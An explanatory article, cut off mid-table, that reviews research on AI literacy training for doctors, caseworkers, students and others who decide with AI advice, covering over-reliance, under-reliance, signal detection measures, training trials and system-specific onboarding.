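# AI literacy training for people who use decision-support systems

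## What does a person who decides with AI advice have to get right?

A decision-support system is software that gives a prediction, score, ranking or recommendation to a person who makes the decision. Doctors, recruiters, caseworkers and officials increasingly use such systems. AI literacy is the knowledge and skill they need to use them in an informed way and to recognise their risks. Training ranges from general lessons about AI to practice on one particular product. All of it aims to help people make better decisions with AI advice, which includes noticing when the advice is wrong.

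In breast screening, a radiologist reads a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) while software marks suspicious regions or suggests a category. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports results from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and reading workload fell by 44%. In recruitment, software may sort four hundred CVs by predicted fit, and the recruiter reads from the top and stops at some point. In child protection, a worker who takes a call about a family may see a risk score before deciding whether to send someone to the home.

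A person who decides with AI advice is a human in the loop, someone who must review or make a decision before an AI system's output takes effect. There are reasons to keep a person in this role even if the software is as accurate as the expert. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond AI advice* that a human expert can answer for a decision legally and ethically, which an algorithm cannot, and that society expects people to audit what the software produces. The law often requires this too. To audit the software effectively and still benefit from it, the person has to tell good recommendations from bad ones and accept the good ones.

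### Four outcomes

Advice is right or wrong, and the person follows it or rejects it.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. All three terms describe behavior, whereas trust is an attitude and a poor measure of reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that someone may report high trust in a system merely because its output matches their own opinion. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated advice instead of checking for oneself, is one of several causes of over-reliance.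 A radiologist who checks an image carefully and still accepts a wrong suggestion has over-relied without automation bias.

The table does not show whether a caseworker had already reached the same answer as the software, in which case they have not really relied on it. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore ask for the person's own answer first, then show the advice and allow a change. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this procedure with stricter scoring, counting over-reliance only when someone abandons a correct first answer for wrong advice. Follow rates are much lower when researchers count only the cases where the person and the software disagreed, so two experiments can report very different rates for similar behaviour.

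### What the outcomes add up to

The share of decisions that come out right is

accuracy = p[c + (1 − c)h₁] + (1 − p)(1 − w)h₀

Here p is the chance that the advice is right, c is the rate at which the person follows right advice, and w is the rate at which the person follows wrong advice. The other two terms describe what happens when the person sets the advice aside and works the case out alone: h₁ is the person's accuracy when the rejected advice was right, h₀ when it was wrong. Someone who ignores right advice can still arrive at the same answer independently, which is why h₁ need not be zero. (Many experimenters count advice as followed whenever the final answer matches it. On that scoring h₁ is zero, and in a yes-or-no decision h₀ is one.)

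In an invented example, a child-protection office handles 1,000 referrals with software that recommends one of three responses and is right 80% of the time. The workers follow right advice in 90% of cases and wrong advice in 70%. When they set the advice aside and decide for themselves, they are right in 50% of the cases where the advice was right and 60% of those where it was wrong. Of the 800 referrals with right advice, they follow it in 720 and set it aside in 80, getting 40 of those right. Of the 200 with wrong advice, they follow it in 140 and set it aside in 60, getting 36 of those right. In total they make 796 right decisions, compared with 800 if the office had followed the software every time.

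The workers rescued 36 cases and spoiled 40. In general, a person is more accurate than the advice only when the rescued share, (1 − p)(1 − w)h₀, is larger than the spoiled share, p(1 − c)(1 − h₁). This is harder when the software is more accurate. If the system in the invented office were right 95% of the time and the workers kept their habits, they would rescue 9 cases per thousand and spoil about 48. Accuracy counts every error equally, but no child-protection office would, so an office might accept some spoiled cases to rescue a few of the gravest ones.

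### Discrimination and suspicion

Suppose the office runs a course that warns the workers that AI makes mistakes, and they become warier of all its advice. They follow wrong advice 47% of the time instead of 70%, and right advice 75% of the time instead of 90%. If their own accuracy stays the same on the cases where they reject the advice, overall accuracy falls from 79.6% to 76.4%. A manager who looked only at how often the workers followed wrong advice would still call the course a success.

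Suppose instead that the course teaches which kinds of referral the software tends to get wrong. The workers still follow right advice 90% of the time but follow wrong advice only 40% of the time, so accuracy rises to 83.2%.

The warning changed how suspicious the workers were of all advice. The lesson on weak spots changed their discrimination, meaning how well they told right advice from wrong. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out signals from noise, has a measure for this:

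d′ = z(c) − z(w)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. The measure d′ (read "d-prime") is the distance between the two follow rates on that scale. A d′ of zero means the person follows wrong advice as often as right advice. In the invented office, d′ is roughly 0.75 both before any course and after the warning, and about 1.5 after the lesson on weak spots.

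Response bias measures general suspicion. It is the average of z(c) and z(w) with the sign reversed, so it is positive for people who tend to reject advice and negative for people who tend to accept it. More suspicion is sometimes the right thing to teach. Berger and colleagues work out that leaning towards acceptance helps when the software is more accurate than the person, and leaning towards rejection can help when the person is more accurate. Overall accuracy can hide whether discernment or suspicion has changed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which people using different interface designs reached similar accuracy, but wanted less evidence before deciding when the design showed a recommendation first. A test of training therefore needs to include both right and wrong advice, because w alone cannot distinguish a discerning user from one who is merely suspicious.

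### How large the problem is

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists had to assign each mammogram a BI-RADS category, the standard classification that guides what happens to the patient next. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the system credibility, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

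Inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of images when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers.

Those drops are very large, but some of the gap may come from the help that right suggestions gave, because the experiment compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with none. The drop could also be quite different in a working clinic. The advice in the experiment was wrong in 30% of the main set, which Sánchez notes is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answer.

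AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a smaller study from July 2026 that compared reading with and without AI. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham asked 10 readers to interpret mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the tool had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. On cancer-free images that the tool had wrongly marked, their specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. A missing mark is therefore also wrong advice, and in this study it was more dangerous than a false mark. The final test set had 60 cases and was deliberately rich in AI errors, so these figures also give little indication of how often such misses occur in practice.

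Two groups of psychologists have since examined the same tendency in the general public, with chatbots as the source of advice.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let participants decline to answer. They chose a language model that got nearly all the questions wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult the AI declined 6% of the time. In a replication with prerecorded AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. Across the later experiments, when nothing was at stake, AI access cut correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one of these experiments that measured confidence, AI access raised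 the mean from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

The researchers then gave people ten cents for each correct answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer had no effect on their pay. The researchers had predicted that money would make people decline more often and that AI access would weaken this effect, but they found no such weakening. In the experiment that repeated the payment rule beside every question, stakes raised the rate of declining from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. People also consulted the AI less, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in much workplace software. With no money at stake, people declined 1% of the time when they saw the advice and 35% of the time without AI. Money doubled the accuracy of those who saw the advice, but only from 7% to 14%.

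For a professional, "I don't know" usually means ordering another test or asking a colleague, and the table of four outcomes has no cell for either. If advice on the screen makes people less likely to do these things, some errors will happen before anyone weighs the advice. But these experiments used film trivia, which is very different from a referral, and because the advice was almost always wrong, they measure w and provide almost no evidence about discrimination.

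The other group, Shaw and Nave at the Wharton School, did vary whether the advice was right. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), they ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using seven reasoning puzzles of a type that invites a quick, wrong answer. Each puzzle came with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. Participants were free to ignore it.

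In the first experiment, people solved 45.8% of the puzzles without the chatbot. With it, they solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. Participants opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time, a d′ (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of about 0.6. Average confidence was nearly 12 points higher among people with access, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces both intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person deliberately hands over one part of a task, as with a calculator, and keeps thinking about the rest.

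Their third experiment bears most directly on training. Some participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. Compared with a control group, they followed wrong answers less often, though still more than half the time (58% against 80%), and followed right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%). Their d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was about 1.2, against 0.3 for the controls. General suspicion would have lowered both rates instead. Because participants received the bonus and the feedback together, the experiment cannot show which of them caused the improvement.

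Over-reliance is the main error in all of these results, but not in every study. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person's own first choice, people switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.4, no better than in the puzzle experiments, but with a strong lean towards rejecting the advice. Part of the contrast arises because these figures count only disagreements. Part of it may reflect a real difference in behaviour, because people who have already committed to an answer have a reason to defend it. Either way, a course that taught such users only to be cautious would make their decisions worse.

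### How far expertise in the job protects

Knowing the work helps a person recognize wrong advice. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years of experience. The experiment included only five readers at that level, however.

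Newer experiments show an even larger gap between less and more experienced people. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology trainees written breast-imaging cases with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was deliberately wrong in half of the evaluations. Early-stage trainees recommended the correct next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For advanced trainees, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers checked scans for bulges in the brain's arteries. False AI findings cut the share of cases that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63.3%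 to 23.3%, while for very experienced readers the share stayed at 63.3%.

The mammography results suggest that even extensive experience doesn't remove the problem, although those two small studies alone could be read as showing that it does. Very experienced readers in the 2023 experiment got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong, and the 10 readers who missed unmarked cancers in 2026 were screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* also reports that domain experts were not immune to the shift in how much evidence people required.

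It is also unclear which term in the formula expertise changes. An expert who sets advice aside is more likely to reach the right answer alone, which raises h₀ and h₁ whether or not the expert is better at spotting bad advice. Berger and colleagues sorted people by their unaided accuracy and found no systematic difference between high and low performers in how they took advice. Expertise may also lead to overconfidence. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues caution that senior clinicians sometimes dismiss a correct alert because it conflicts with an impression they have already formed. Adding AI training to medical training does not guarantee protection either, since Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians who had completed an AI-literacy course.

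## Does general teaching about AI change how far people rely on it?

General teaching about AI explains how these systems produce their output, where they tend to fail and how to use them sensibly, without covering particular products. It is cheap because an employer can give everyone the same lesson, but its effect on people's decisions is harder to establish.

If a physician still follows wrong advice after taking an AI course, the course was not enough, but it may have helped, because an untrained colleague might have followed wrong advice even more often. To measure the effect, researchers need to compare people who had the teaching with people who did not, preferably assigned at random, and give both groups advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Researchers have tested lessons lasting from a few minutes to 20 hours. The comparison with untrained people gets weaker as the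 lessons get longer, and the 20-hour trials have no such comparison.

### A few minutes of reading

The experiment that best meets these conditions is also one of the smallest. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, studied 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. After random assignment and a few exclusions, 19 students read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and risks, and how to prompt it well, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only the opening part, which gave a general introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The full text took 4.3 minutes on average and the opening part 0.9, so the added teaching took about three and a half minutes.

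Each student then saw eight puzzles from a maths competition for seventh- and eighth-graders, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer below it. Four of the answers were right, and four were wrong but plausible. The student decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer. Anyone who declined chose from four other options, so a student who rejected a right answer could not get the puzzle right.

| | Read the full text | Read only the introduction |
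|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance (followed wrong advice) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Under-reliance (rejected right advice) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Appropriate first decisions, with half the advice right | 57.2% | 62.5% |
| Appropriate first decisions, if 90% of the advice were right | 62% | 77% |
| d′ (how well people tell right advice from wrong) | 0.37 | 0.73 |

The first two rows are the measured results, and the others are calculated from them. Students who read the full text followed right advice 63.2% of the time and rejected wrong advice 51.3% of the time. With equal amounts of right and wrong advice, the share of appropriate first decisions is the average of the two rates, 57.2%. The other group followed right advice 80.9% of the time and rejected wrong advice 44.1% of the time, for an average of 62.5%.

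Few workplaces would keep a system that was wrong half the time. If 90% of the advice were right and the students behaved the same way, the readers of the full text would make appropriate decisions 62% of the time (0.9 × 63.2 + 0.1 × 51.3), and the other group would do so 77% of the time.

With 36 students, these figures are very uncertain. The rise in under-reliance was statistically significant, but the fall in over-reliance was not. The means and standard deviations that Puppart and Aru give imply a 95% confidence interval for over-reliance from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. For under-reliance, the interval is from a rise of about 2 points to a rise of about 33. The text could therefore have reduced over-reliance substantially without this experiment detecting it. The two values of d′ come from group averages, and nobody has tested whether the difference between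 them could be due to chance.

The exclusions also matter in a sample of this size. Puppart and Aru dropped five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the full text, but did not apply that rule to the short one. The comparison is therefore between relatively careful readers of the full text and everyone who was given the short one. If this biased the result, it probably favoured the full text.

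A text about ChatGPT's mistakes might make students reject its correct answers by making them more suspicious of everything it produces. Puppart and Aru doubt this explanation because general suspicion should also have reduced over-reliance. However, over-reliance did fall by 7 points, and the confidence interval includes a fall as large as the rise in under-reliance, so general suspicion remains a good candidate.

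The text did not make the students take longer to decide whether to use an answer. Both groups took about 1.6 minutes on average. Across both groups, students who spent longer on the wrong answers rejected more of them, but the same was true of the right answers, so the finding does not clearly support advice to slow down.

The students also found it much easier to reject a wrong answer than to find the right one. They rejected wrong answers 69 times but went on to solve the puzzle in only 22 of those cases (32%). A lesson about AI can do little about this, because at that point the students lacked the ability to solve the puzzle.

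Two earlier experiments with short texts had better results, according to Puppart and Aru's summary. Chiang and Yin (2021) warned people that an AI model performs worse on data unlike the data it has seen before, and this significantly reduced over-reliance. Morrill and Noetel (2023) gave university students a five-minute AI-literacy text and found less over-reliance and less under-reliance. A fall in both means the students became better at judging when to rely on the AI, which is the aim of such a text. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust the simulated systems in earlier experiments differently from ChatGPT. The participants' age may also matter.

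The content of the lesson may be another reason. Chiang and Yin warned people to be careful when a case looked unfamiliar. A list of ways chatbots fail gives a student little help in deciding whether the answer to a particular puzzle is wrong.

A trial on health questions is consistent with this idea, although it did not measure behaviour. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT* presents results from 592 Australian adults without a university education, all of whom had recently used ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to a short animation, a set of images or a control group. Participants then rated how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT various health questions. For riskier questions, which normally need a clinician's interpretation, average intention was 2.42 out of 5 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12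 in the control group. The groups did not differ on less risky questions.

The participants therefore became more cautious only about the riskier questions, which is better than becoming cautious about everything. They also knew more about ChatGPT than the control group and trusted it less. But nobody in the trial asked ChatGPT anything or had to judge an answer. Stated intentions are a weak guide to what people do when they are worried about a symptom, and deciding whether to ask ChatGPT is a different skill from deciding whether to believe its answer.

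### Ninety minutes to two hours

A longer course can include practice as well as warnings. It also costs more to test, so researchers have usually left out part of the comparison.

*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* (Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues, 2026) tested 326 general practitioners and internists from 39 countries. The doctors took a multiple-choice test on clinical cases, watched a 90-minute online course and then took a second test of similar difficulty. The course covered privacy, ethics and the uses of AI in diagnosis and treatment, and it told the doctors to examine the AI's reasoning instead of simply accepting its output. The average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share of doctors who reached the 80% pass mark rose from 6.4% to 58.6%.

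These are large gains, but the doctors could use GPT-4 only in the second test, and a chatbot that is good at medical exam questions could have produced most of the improvement without any course. Qunaibi and colleagues explain that an untrained control group would have been impractical because the course was people's main reason for taking part. The researchers could still have learned a great deal by testing the doctors with GPT-4 before the course. Dropout is also a problem because only 326 of the 1,665 eligible doctors finished, and they were probably the keenest.

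*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop in a French middle school for pupils in grades 8 and 9, aged about 13 to 15. The study included an untrained group. In the workshop, pupils learned how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be incomplete or wrong, and they discussed faulty answers. Then, in small groups, they received a goal and a draft prompt, predicted whether it would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

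Two days later, pupils used a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini, to solve six science problems that the workshop had not used. Some of the pupils had attended the workshop and others had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and nobody told the pupils.

The school assigned whole classes to the workshop or the control group according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. They gave similar answers to a questionnaire about AI beforehand, but Clerc and colleagues had no measure of their ability in science. Of the 162 pupils who began, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, and 19 more did not complete all six problems, leaving 76 trained pupils and 40 untrained ones. This also made the groups less comparable, because the pupils lost from the trained group might have done worse than those who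 remained.

The trained pupils accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% among the untrained. They accepted 74.4% of the good prompts, compared with 79.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. The training may have helped pupils tell good prompts from incomplete ones, or it may only have made them choosier about all the prompts. The direct test of how well they told the two apart was inconclusive. Average d′, the measure used, was 0.53 in the trained group and 0.28 in the untrained group, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.15).

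The trained pupils did better on other measures. After accepting an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for untrained pupils. The trained pupils' judgements of whether the chatbot had answered correctly also matched the quality of the prompt more closely, and their final answers scored slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

The workshop may also have made unnecessary rejections less harmful. Untrained pupils scored about 4 points out of 20 lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they kept one, whereas trained pupils scored no lower. Being too suspicious does less damage when people have a sound alternative. The result concerns prompts, and a caseworker who rejects a risk score has to make a rather different kind of decision alone. Still, the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance would not show this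 benefit of teaching.

The workshop mixed explanation with practice, so the study cannot show which of them mattered. The pupils in Estonia who read about ChatGPT's faults had no practice, which may be why their results were worse, but the two studies also differ in age group, task, outcome and length. The French test came two days after the workshop, and nobody has reported how the pupils behaved later.

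The pupils' questionnaires gave a different picture of the workshop. Their ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes changed little and were practically unrelated to their marks (a correlation of 0.01). In other cases, training does raise questionnaire scores. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the role of a language model scored 55.2 on an AI-literacy questionnaire, against 51.4 for a control group. The largest gains were in items on data and programming, and the items on persuasion by AI showed no reliable difference. A higher questionnaire score is therefore not enough to show that someone will catch wrong advice.

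### Twenty hours

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran two randomised trials with physicians in Pakistan. Every physician in both trials had completed 20 hours of training, the longest course in these experiments, which included how to recognise an AI system's mistakes.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of over-reliance among 44 doctors in the summer of 2025. The doctors had taken a course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual reference sources. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors and left the recommendations unchanged for the other half.

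Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They gave marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors who received advice without planted errors scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases where the advice had no planted errors and in 76.1% of cases where it did.

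These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were unaltered. If the doctors did equally well on the unaltered cases in both groups, the difference on the other three cases must have been about 28 points. The doctors were also free to ignore the chatbot, and about 70% of the participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

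So these doctors were still vulnerable to serious over-reliance after 20 hours of training, which included lessons on critical evaluation. An organisation that expects such a course to make its staff a dependable check on AI should take this result seriously. But it doesn't show that the training had no effect, because the trial had no untrained group for comparison. In its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), Akhtar and colleagues describe two groups, both of which had the training and advice from GPT-4o.

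The trial is consistent with the course having helped, had no effect or made matters worse, depending on how many points untrained doctors would have lost to the same planted errors. To use invented figures, if they would have lost 25 points, the course prevented almost half of the damage. If they would have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost 8, it made matters worse.

Both groups in the trial had a chatbot, so the 14-point difference measures the harm of the planted errors compared with unaltered recommendations. The trial also doesn't show that flawed advice was worse than no advice, because a doctor working alone might have scored lower than either group. It does show that the training was not enough to protect doctors from the errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* has since tested a nudge as an additional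 safeguard with 72 AI-trained physicians.

The other Pakistani trial, published in *Nature Health*, did include doctors who worked without AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, researchers randomly assigned doctors trained to use LLMs to work with either GPT-4o and conventional resources or conventional resources alone. Fifty-eight doctors completed the trial. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

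All the doctors in this trial had taken the course, and only access to GPT-4o was randomly assigned. The 27.5 points therefore measure the effect of GPT-4o, which could be the same for doctors who had not taken the course. Doctors could also score high with AI by accepting its answers uncritically. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so a doctor who copied all its answers would have scored higher on average than one who weighed them.

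However, the university, LUMS, states that the doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi attributes this to red flags and details of the patient's situation that the AI seems to have missed. Doctors can contribute this kind of knowledge, but the trial does not show whether the training helped them use it.

Some researchers have tried to fill the gap by comparing trials. In 2024, Goh and colleagues published an experiment with a similar design, but the doctors in it took no such course. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those with conventional resources alone, a difference that was not significant. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions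 recent work suggesting that AI support may help more when doctors also receive AI-literacy training.

In the 2024 trial, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources, and doctors who could use the model gained only 2 of those points. In Pakistan, the corresponding gap was about 39 points, and the doctors gained 27.5 of them. The trained doctors in Pakistan therefore gained around 70% of the possible benefit, while the untrained doctors in the 2024 trial gained about an eighth.

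Training could explain this, but so could other differences between the trials. The Pakistani doctors scored far lower without AI than the doctors in the earlier trial, which gave them more reason to accept its answers. They also used a later model, GPT-4o, and had 75 minutes instead of 60. The doctors may also have improved because they were more willing to follow the chatbot, whether or not they could tell good answers from bad. That would raise scores when the advice is mostly right and lower them when someone plants errors in it. This explanation fits the results of the two Pakistani trials at least as well as better judgement does.

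### Does knowing about AI make people overconfident?

A course could do harm if it makes people feel like experts without making them better at judging advice. Several researchers have looked for signs of this, mostly by comparing people who already differ in what they know about AI.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, and people who know a little to trust it too much because they have not yet learned its limits. They expected people who know a lot to come closer to the right level of trust. They tested this in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, which the survey attributed to an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The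 recommendation was right or wrong at random.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1, combining quiz questions, familiarity with AI and experience of using it. People with a moderate score were the most likely to switch after advice from the algorithm. According to the regression coefficients, the odds of switching peaked at a score of about 0.42, where they were roughly 30% higher than at a score of zero. At 0.86, the highest score in the sample, the odds were about the same as at zero.

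The curve is real, but it describes how often people switched their answers, and a switch from a wrong answer to right advice counts the same as a switch from a right answer to wrong advice. A peak in the middle could therefore mean more over-reliance, less under-reliance or both. The high end of the scale is also weak evidence about real expertise, since only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. Finally, the participants received no training. People who have read a lot about AI differ from others in education, occupation and much else, so a course that moves someone along the scale might not change their behaviour as the curve suggests.

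West Point, the United States Army's academy, teaches all its cadets to work with AI tools. In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets in 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets changed their answer after advice 14% of the time, compared with 23% in the general public. The cadets' quiz-based knowledge score was about twice as high.

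The cadets were more likely than the public to see beneficial uses for AI, but also more likely to worry about its dangers. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust is better calibrated and that military education may be part of the reason, though they say they cannot prove it.

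The comparison has a serious weakness because the two groups differed in skill. In the practice rounds, before any advice appeared, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is close to chance when there are only two possible answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and Horowitz and Kahn had already found that participants who did better in practice switched less often. The cadets may therefore have kept their answers because they were more skilled. They were also more often male, knew they might one day have to make such decisions in combat, and took the survey three years later than the public did.

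The cadets' results also fit poorly with the earlier curve. Their average background score was 0.41, almost exactly where Horowitz and Kahn's curve peaks, so the curve would predict more switching among them than among the public, whose average was 0.25. Kahn and colleagues changed how they calculated that score, so it is hard to compare across the two papers. Even so, the cadets' results do not confirm that people with more knowledge have moved past a peak of overconfidence.

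Self-reported familiarity with machine learning was also associated with less reliance in a clinical experiment. According to Puppart and Aru, Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found that clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who called themselves "extremely familiar". This comparison has the same limitation as the others, because the clinicians' familiarity predated the experiment.

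The clearest sign of overconfidence comes from Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which describes two experiments by Daniela da Silva Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues. About 500 participants answered logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, and half of them could use ChatGPT. Participants then estimated how well they had done and earned extra money if the estimate was accurate.

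ChatGPT users answered more questions correctly, but they overestimated their results, and those who considered themselves more AI literate overestimated them more. This reverses the usual pattern, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most. Most users sent ChatGPT only one prompt per question, often a copy of the question, and accepted the answer. Welsch suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people interact with these systems well.

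The finding concerns people's estimates of their own success, not whether the more literate participants followed wrong answers more often. Someone can overestimate a test score and still check each answer carefully, although the single prompts suggest that few did. Participants also rated their own AI literacy. People who tend to overrate their abilities may well overrate both their AI literacy and their test results, in which case a course would not be the cause.

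Studies that taught people about AI give mixed results on confidence. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, students who read the full text were no more confident in their answers than the others (an average of 3.58 out of 5, compared with 3.67). The doctors in the study by Qunaibi and colleagues became more confident in AI's accuracy and more willing to use it with patients. Their added confidence may have been justified, but it may have come more from having just used GPT-4 in a test than from the course.

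## How can onboarding teach users where one particular system fails?

General lessons about AI give a caseworker little help in judging a particular risk score. Onboarding, the training people receive before they first use a system, can be more specific because it covers that system's strengths, weaknesses and place in their work. In the invented child-protection office, a lesson on the kinds of referral the software tended to get wrong raised accuracy, while a general warning lowered it. A real office would first have to find those weak spots, then describe them well enough for workers to recognise one in a new referral.

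### What pathologists wanted to know

For *Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019), a Google team interviewed 21 pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted some information before using the system. They wanted to know its strengths and limits, what its developers had designed it to do best, and its "point of view", such as whether it tends to grade cancers severely. They compared this to what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion.

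*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team writing onboarding for a real prostate cancer assistant found this information hard to provide. The usual performance figures did not help pathologists decide when to rely on the assistant, because they did not know how accurate they themselves were on the same kinds of case. The team therefore compared the AI with general pathologists. The AI was especially good at telling grade group 1, the least severe, from grade group 2, and pathologists sometimes graded group 1 cancers too high. The onboarding therefore advised pathologists who were unsure between the two groups to consider the AI's answer carefully when it chose group 1.

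Some of the other information did not exist yet. Pathologists asked how the AI performed on difficult material such as crushed tissue, but the team had labelled its images only by cancer grade. It added finer labels later, mainly to improve the AI. Different engineers knew about different odd mistakes the system made, such as marking half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy. The pathologists worried more about missed tumours than false alarms, since they could check a false alarm but nothing would draw their attention to a missed tumour. The developers adjusted the AI to miss fewer tumours.

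When a hospital or agency buys a system with only an overall accuracy figure, someone has to test it on the kinds of cases its users see before anyone can write onboarding that teaches them where it fails.

### The human-AI card

A human-AI card is a one-page summary of such information. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues used one in an experiment where people decided whether a blurred photograph taken from a car contained a traffic light (*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, 2023).

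| Line on the card | Traffic-light entry | What a user can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI accuracy | 78% | More than one answer in five is wrong |
| Average human accuracy | 72% | The AI is somewhat better than a typical person |
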